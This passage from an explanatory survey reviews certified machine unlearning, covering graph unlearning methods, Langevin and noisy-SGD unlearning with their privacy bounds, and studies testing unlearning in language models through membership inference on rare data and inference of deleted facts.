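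Their own method, ScaleGUN, approximates the propagation. A node passes a value to its neighbours only when the value exceeds a threshold, and after a deletion ScaleGUN corrects the values only around the affected nodes. This makes the mixed features slightly wrong, but Yi and Wei proved that the error adds little to the leftover gradient, so the noise can still hide it. ScaleGUN removed the 5,000 links in 20 seconds with the same guarantee, $\varepsilon = 1$ and $\delta = 0.0001$.

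Others have extended certified removal to new kinds of requests and graphs. *Unlearning Algorithmic Biases over Graphs* (2025) derives refined bounds for SGC and GPR models for cases where a developer deletes chosen features from all nodes at once to make the predictions fairer. *Certified Signed Graph Unlearning* (2025) deals with graphs whose links can be positive or negative, showing trust or distrust, for example.

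A harder problem is that the proofs cover only linear models with a convex loss. They don't cover GPR-GNN itself, which applies a neural network before its propagation steps. As a workaround, Chien and colleagues suggested training a feature extractor such as GIANT on public data that nobody can ask to withdraw, and applying certified removal only to a linear classifier on top. Without such data, the extractor would need to be trained with differential privacy. Chien's later theory of unlearning by noisy training does not require convexity.

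In *Efficiently Forgetting What You Have Learned in Graph Representation Learning via Projection*, Cong and Mahdavi (2023) replaced the Newton step with Projector, a method that removes from the weights everything that depends on the deleted nodes' features. They developed it for linear models, then extended it to non-linear ones. In the tests by Jain and colleagues, Projector deleted 10% of the nodes in ogbn-arxiv in 0.3 seconds. But the tested version works only with a special linear model, which took more than three hours to train on that graph, compared with ten seconds for a GCN.

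*IDEA* (Dong, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) proposed a form of certified removal that is not tied to one GNN design and can also delete just some of a node's features. Jain and colleagues concluded that its error bounds become large on big graphs. After IDEA deleted 10% of the nodes in roman-empire, the graph of words and grammatical roles, the unlearned GCN agreed with a retrained one on only 53% of the test nodes. The unlearned model was more accurate than the retrained one, 48% against 41%, so a test of accuracy alone would have missed this disagreement.

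### Independent tests

Jain and colleagues tested Chien's method and ScaleGUN separately from the rest, because both need linear models and handle several classes by training a yes-or-no classifier for each. Both stayed close to retraining on homophilic graphs. On two heterophilic graphs, ScaleGUN lost much of its accuracy, while Chien's method remained fairly stable. Jain and colleagues still regard the certified methods as a "theoretical baseline" and not yet a practical solution.

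In *Lethe*, D'Angelo, Gullo and colleagues (2026) deleted 5% of the links in five graphs and found that three certified methods, Chien's, ScaleGUN and CEU, were too slow to be worthwhile on all but the smallest graphs. This doesn't contradict Yi and Wei's result, since the 5,000 links they deleted were only about 0.0003% of the links in ogbn-papers100M. The savings therefore depend on deleting a small share of the data at a time.

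D'Angelo and colleagues also tested the models against an attacker who sees the unlearned model and the remaining graph, and tries to tell deleted links from pairs of nodes that were never linked. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect detection. On Photo, one attack scored 0.538 against the original linear model, 0.542 against a retrained one and 0.621 after Chien's method. They concluded that the formal guarantee does not reliably make attacks less successful.

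Certified removal guarantees that the unlearned model will resemble a retrained one, so part of this criticism does not apply to it. Retraining does not always hide a link. On Flickr, the same attack scored 0.906 against the retrained linear model, presumably because the links can be inferred from the remaining data. At $\varepsilon = 1$, the guarantee also allows a difference as large as the one on Photo.

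The comparison with retraining is also doubtful. On Photo, the model was 92.4% accurate after unlearning by Chien's method, compared with 87.3% for the original model and 85.7% for the retrained one. Deleting links is unlikely to improve a model that much, so Chien's method probably used a different training procedure from the other two models. The guarantee compares an unlearned model only with one retrained by the same procedure. On Flickr, the retrained model was 44.9% accurate, but the model unlearned by Chien's method was 5.3% accurate, which is too low to be useful even with a guarantee.

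## Unlearning by noisy training, and tests on language models

The Newton-step method requires a loss with a single lowest point, but a neural network's loss can have many. At Georgia Tech, Chien developed a method that does not have this requirement and replaces the one-off correction with further training. Chien, Wang and colleagues (2024) introduced it in *Langevin Unlearning*, a NeurIPS spotlight paper.

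### Langevin unlearning

The developer first trains the model with noisy gradient descent. Each step moves the weights $x$ a short way down the slope of the loss $f_D$ and adds random noise:

$$x_{t+1} = \Pi\left(x_t - \eta \nabla f_D(x_t) + \sqrt{2\eta\sigma^2}\,W_t\right).$$

Here $\eta$ is the step size, $\sigma$ sets the noise level, and $W_t$ is a fresh draw of Gaussian noise. The operation $\Pi$ pulls the weights back if they go further than a distance $R$ from zero. The noise keeps the weights moving, but the probability of finding them in any given region eventually stops changing. Chien and colleagues proved that each dataset leads to exactly one such long-run distribution, regardless of where training starts or how many low points the loss has.

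Training on a dataset with one different record would give a slightly different distribution of weights. The largest possible gap between the two distributions is the initial privacy loss $\varepsilon_0$, which is an ordinary differential privacy (DP) guarantee. When a request arrives, the developer deletes the record and continues the same noisy training on the updated data. (In the proofs, another record takes its place, so the dataset keeps its size.) The distribution then moves towards the one that retraining from scratch would give, and the developer stops once the privacy loss has fallen to the target $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon_0$ is already as low as $\varepsilon$, DP training alone is enough.

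The salary example from the first section shows the loss falling. Suppose each step moves the estimate halfway to the average of the current data and adds noise with a standard deviation of 1,000 dollars. With all ten salaries, the estimate settles into a bell curve centred on 52,000, with a standard deviation of about 1,155. Without the deleted salary, the curve would have the same width but be centred on 50,000. After the deletion, three more steps move the centre to 51,000, 50,500 and 50,250. Chien and colleagues measure the gap between two distributions by their Rényi divergence, which averages a power $\alpha$ of the ratio between the probabilities and converts into the usual $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$. For $\alpha = 2$, the divergence starts at 3 and falls to 0.75, 0.19 and 0.05.

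For models in general, Chien and colleagues proved that after $K$ unlearning steps

$$\varepsilon \le \varepsilon_0\, e^{-(R_0 + R_1 + \dots + R_{K-1})/\alpha},$$

where $R_k$ is the progress that the proof guarantees at step $k$. In the salary example $R_k$ is 0.75, so the bound guarantees a fall of only 31% per step, when the real fall is 75%. A developer relying on the bound would take 11 steps to get from 3 to 0.05 instead of three.

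More noise makes the model less accurate, but it also lowers $\varepsilon_0$, so unlearning takes fewer steps. This trade-off is favourable when the training loss is strongly convex, meaning that it curves upwards by at least a minimum amount everywhere. Halving the noise level then quadruples the bound on $\varepsilon_0$, but this adds only a fixed number of steps because each step shrinks the privacy loss by a constant factor.

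Chien and colleagues tested this by deleting 100 images at once from logistic regression models, which are strongly convex with the usual penalty on large weights. At $\sigma = 0.05$, the initial privacy loss was about 100, which is no protection, and further noisy training reduced it to 1. Across all the noise levels they tried, unlearning took at most about 2,500 steps, compared with the 10,000 they allowed for retraining, and accuracy was similar. The comparison somewhat favors unlearning, because they started retraining from random values around 1,000, far from the solution.

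### The cost of dropping convexity

Two training runs on the same data with the same noise always move closer together if the loss is strongly convex, but they can settle near different low points if the loss has many. The proof replaces convexity with a condition on the distribution of the weights called a log-Sobolev inequality, which roughly limits how far the distribution can split into separate regions that noisy training rarely crosses between. A constant $C$ measures how bad the split may be, and a larger $C$ means slower guaranteed progress. The noise and the limit $R$ on the weights ensure that $C$ is finite for any smooth loss, meaning one whose slope changes gradually.

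The general bound on $C$ is finite but can be enormous, because it contains a factor of at least $\exp(2R^2/(\eta\sigma^2))$. With $R = 1$, $\eta = 0.1$ and $\sigma = 0.5$, this factor is $e^{80}$, and a fully trained model would need more than $10^{37}$ steps before the proof guaranteed that the privacy loss had halved. Chien and colleagues acknowledge that the non-convex bound is too loose to use, which is why all their experiments are on strongly convex problems. They later corrected two calculation errors that Ahmed Mehdi Inane had found, slightly changing the results for losses that are not strongly convex.

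### Training in mini-batches

Langevin unlearning computes each step from the whole dataset, but developers usually train large models on small batches of records. The same four researchers extended the approach to these mini-batches in *Certified Machine Unlearning via Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent* (Chien, Wang and colleagues, 2024), also at NeurIPS. This time they assumed a convex loss.

Their proof follows the distance between the weights of two runs that share the same noise and the same order of batches but differ in one record. That record affects one batch in each pass through the data, where it can push the runs apart by at most $2\eta M/b$. Here $b$ is the batch size and $M$ is the largest gradient any record can produce. If the loss is strongly convex, every step also multiplies the distance by a factor $c$ below 1. For a fully trained model, this gives

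$$\varepsilon \le \frac{\alpha Z^2}{2\eta\sigma^2}\,c^{2Kn/b}$$

after $K$ passes over $n$ records, where $Z$ is the largest distance possible when unlearning starts. In the salary example, this formula gives the true rate, a fourfold fall per step. Smaller batches mean more steps in each pass, so unlearning needs fewer passes, but very small ones make the model less accurate and less stable.

The new proof also gives a better bound for requests that arrive one after another. Distances add up, so the bound on the privacy loss grows linearly with the number of requests. In the Langevin proof, each request doubles the order $\alpha$, and the bound grows exponentially.

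Chien and colleagues compared the methods on 100 deletions at $\varepsilon = 1$. With batches of 128, the new method needed about 2% as many passes as Langevin unlearning or Descent-to-Delete, an earlier method that uses the whole dataset at each step. With the whole dataset as one batch, it needed about 10%. Accuracy was similar throughout. When the whole dataset is one batch, each step of the new method is the same computation as in Langevin unlearning, so its advantage over that method comes entirely from a better proof. For a single deletion, the Langevin bound was tighter.

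If the loss is convex but not strongly convex, the guarantee is much weaker. The privacy loss falls only in proportion to $1/K$, and the starting distance can grow with every pass of the original training. In an example from Chien and colleagues, the advantage over retraining is certain only if training took fewer than 640 passes.

Chien and Li soon removed the convexity assumption from a related problem, bounding the privacy loss of the original training. Standard accounting adds up the privacy loss of every step, as if an attacker saw all the intermediate models, so the total grows without limit. If the developer releases only the final model, the privacy loss can level off. Asoodeh and Diaz (2023), in *Privacy Loss of Noisy Stochastic Gradient Descent Might Converge*, had shown this for some non-convex loss functions. Chien and Li (2024), in *Convergent Privacy Loss of Noisy-SGD without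 Convexity and Smoothness*, proved a bound that also improves on earlier ones for strongly convex loss functions. They require the weights to stay in a bounded region and the gradient to be Hölder continuous, so it may change faster than smoothness allows but cannot jump. The bound is for DP, and Chien and colleagues say in the mini-batch paper that it is unclear whether the same can be done for unlearning.

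### Later work on non-convex models

Koloskova, Allouah and colleagues (2025), in *Certified Unlearning for Neural Networks*, objected that Chien's theory and its competitors all need a smooth loss, which excludes many common networks. Most also require the developer to know how smooth the loss is, which is feasible only for simple models. The paper's method continues training on the remaining data while adding noise, and caps the size of either the gradients or the weights. It assumes nothing about the loss or how the developer trained the original model.

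Mu and Klabjan (2026) point out in *Descend or Rewind?* that this guarantee is weaker than certified removal, because Koloskova and colleagues compare the unlearned model with the result of running the same unlearning procedure on a model that never saw the deleted data, rather than with that model itself. Mu and Klabjan also note that neither of Chien's methods covers mini-batch training on non-convex losses. They proved certified removal for that case with a method that returns to a saved earlier version of the model and trains from there without the deleted data. The method adds noise only at the end, so it works on models trained in the ordinary way, whereas Chien's methods require noise from the start.

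But they prove a limit only on the average distance between the unlearned and retrained weights. One version of their formula therefore requires $1/\sqrt{\delta}$ times as much noise as a strict limit of the same size would, which is 100 times as much at $\delta = 0.0001$. They also still assume a smooth loss.

Other researchers have built on Chien's approach. *Certified Per-Instance Unlearning Using Individual Sensitivity Bounds* (2026) uses the same kind of noisy updates but adapts the guarantee to the record to be deleted. *Counterfactual Certification for Sequential Unlearning with Long-Run Performance Guarantees* (2026) uses Langevin unlearning with the bound for strongly convex losses as a baseline.

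### Privacy tests on language models

None of Chien's guarantees is usable for large language models. Developers rely on methods without proofs, which researchers usually test by deleting random training records and running membership inference attacks. Wei, Li and colleagues (2024), whose project Chien advised, argued in *Underestimated Privacy Risks for Minority Populations in Large Language Model Unlearning* that these tests miss the people most at risk. Models tend to memorize unusual records more strongly, and a random sample rarely includes them. In the Enron collection of company emails, for example, Houston's area code 713 appears 135,307 times and Allentown's 484 appears once.

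Wei and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 and Llama-2 7B on such data and deleted 1% of the training records in three ways. First, they deleted random emails. Second, they put the rarest area code into those same emails before training and then deleted them, so any difference in leakage had to come from the code. Third, they deleted emails that originally contained rare codes. They repeated the experiment with email domains and with the years of European court judgments.

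They used three attacks. One checks how well the model predicts a text, another adjusts this for how easily the text compresses, and the third, Min-K%, looks only at the words the model found least likely. The leakage score is the relative difference between an attack's success on the unlearned model and on a retrained one, so a perfect method scores zero. These are the scores for GPT-2 and phone numbers under the Min-K% attack:

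| Method | Random emails | Same emails with a rare code | Real emails with rare codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| No unlearning | 0.300 | 0.447 | 0.524 |
| Train on random words in place of the deleted text | 0.258 | 0.401 | 0.447 |
| Retrain the last layers only | 0.092 | 0.215 | 0.223 |
| Continue training the last layers only | 0.298 | 0.435 | 0.514 |
| Gradient ascent (reverse training on the deleted data) | 0.151 | 0.242 | 0.171 |
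| NegGrad+ (gradient ascent plus training on kept data) | 0.293 | 0.435 | 0.511 |
| SCRUB (similar, guided by the original model) | 0.295 | 0.450 | 0.527 |
| Langevin unlearning | 0.160 | 0.258 | 0.264 |

Wei and colleagues count the two last-layer methods as one, which makes six approaches. Leakage was at least 20% higher for rare data in most combinations of method, attack, dataset and model. There were exceptions, especially with Llama-2, where gradient ascent made the deleted emails stand out as unusually unfamiliar. This effect was stronger for random emails than for rare ones.

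Much of the gap exists before any unlearning. The original GPT-2 model leaked 75% more about the emails with rare codes than about random ones. After Langevin unlearning, the model leaked about half as much as the original in both cases, so the method did not work proportionally worse on rare data. But more information about people with unusual data still leaked afterwards. Standard tests therefore understate the risk to these people, though the cause seems to be mainly what the model memorized in training.

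Wei and colleagues report that Langevin unlearning offered the best balance between privacy and the quality of the model's text, and they suggest that noise may be crucial. They used the method without its guarantee. Some of its advantage may come from the original training, because it was the only method that added noise during that stage.

### Facts that a model can still infer

*Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Wei, Niu and colleagues, 2025), which Chien co-authored, studies knowledge unlearning, or making a model forget a fact, which is a different task from deleting someone's emails. The paper counts a fact as forgotten only if a capable adversary can no longer infer it from other knowledge in the model.

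For each of two models, Llama-3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B, they chose 200 facts the model had learned and applied five unlearning methods. They then asked the unlearned model about related facts and collected those it still affirmed with enough confidence, in chains of up to three links. Another language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, rated from 0 to 5 how strongly these facts supported the deleted one. Its ratings correlated strongly with those of three doctoral students on 50 test cases.

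In one case, a model appeared to have unlearned that B+H Architects created Brookfield Place in Toronto. But its outputs still indicated that the firm was known for Brookfield Office Properties and that this company owned Brookfield Place. The judge could infer the deleted fact from these two statements.

The measured effectiveness of unlearning fell by at least 20% in most settings once the tests also counted related facts, and by more than 30% in over half of them. Some of the largest drops mean little because the method barely worked even without counting those facts. One score fell by 74%, but only from 0.027 to 0.007, where 1 is complete forgetting. The better methods give clearer evidence, such as a fall from 0.389 to 0.244 on Qwen for one version of NPO, which trains the model to give the deleted facts a lower probability.

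Thorough forgetting often damaged a model's knowledge of nearby facts. On Llama-3, one version of NegGrad+ still scored 0.904 on forgetting when related facts were included, but the model kept its original answers to only 17.5% of questions about nearby facts that should not have changed. No method consistently did well on both measures.

### From extending guarantees to defining forgetting

Chien's talks show a similar change of subject. At Georgia Tech's *CSIP Seminar* in February 2024, Chien presented the challenges for unlearning theory as extending guarantees to graphs and to non-convex problems. In a March 2025 talk at Georgia Tech, Chien put the pitfalls of testing language models first and the theory second. In the abstract of a 2026 talk at Academia Sinica, Taiwan's national research academy, Chien asks "what do we truly mean by 'forgetting'?" and announces an attempt to formalise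 knowledge unlearning, calling it "significantly different from unlearning for privacy".

Chien still values guarantees, and wrote on Bluesky in December 2024 that theory is needed to prevent the worst case. The study of rare data supports this view, because its results depended heavily on which records the researchers chose to delete, while a proof covers every record.

In *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining*, Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues (2026) propose using "untraining" for removing the influence of particular records, and keeping "unlearning" for removing a whole concept or behaviour from some examples of it. In their terms, all of Chien's certified methods perform untraining. Many documents mention that Mount Fuji is a volcano, so a model retrained without one of them could still state this fact. Untraining that document should give the same result, whereas unlearning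 the fact should remove it from the model. The two goals coincide only if the deleted records include every example of the concept in the training data.

Even with this distinction, researchers define the unlearning of knowledge differently. Triantafillou and colleagues define success by comparison with a model retrained without any example of the concept, while Wei and colleagues consider only what an adversary can infer. A model retrained without any text that credits B+H Architects with Brookfield Place could still encode who owns the building and which company the firm is known for. Depending on which texts count as examples, it could meet the first standard but fail the second, because an adversary could infer the link from those facts.
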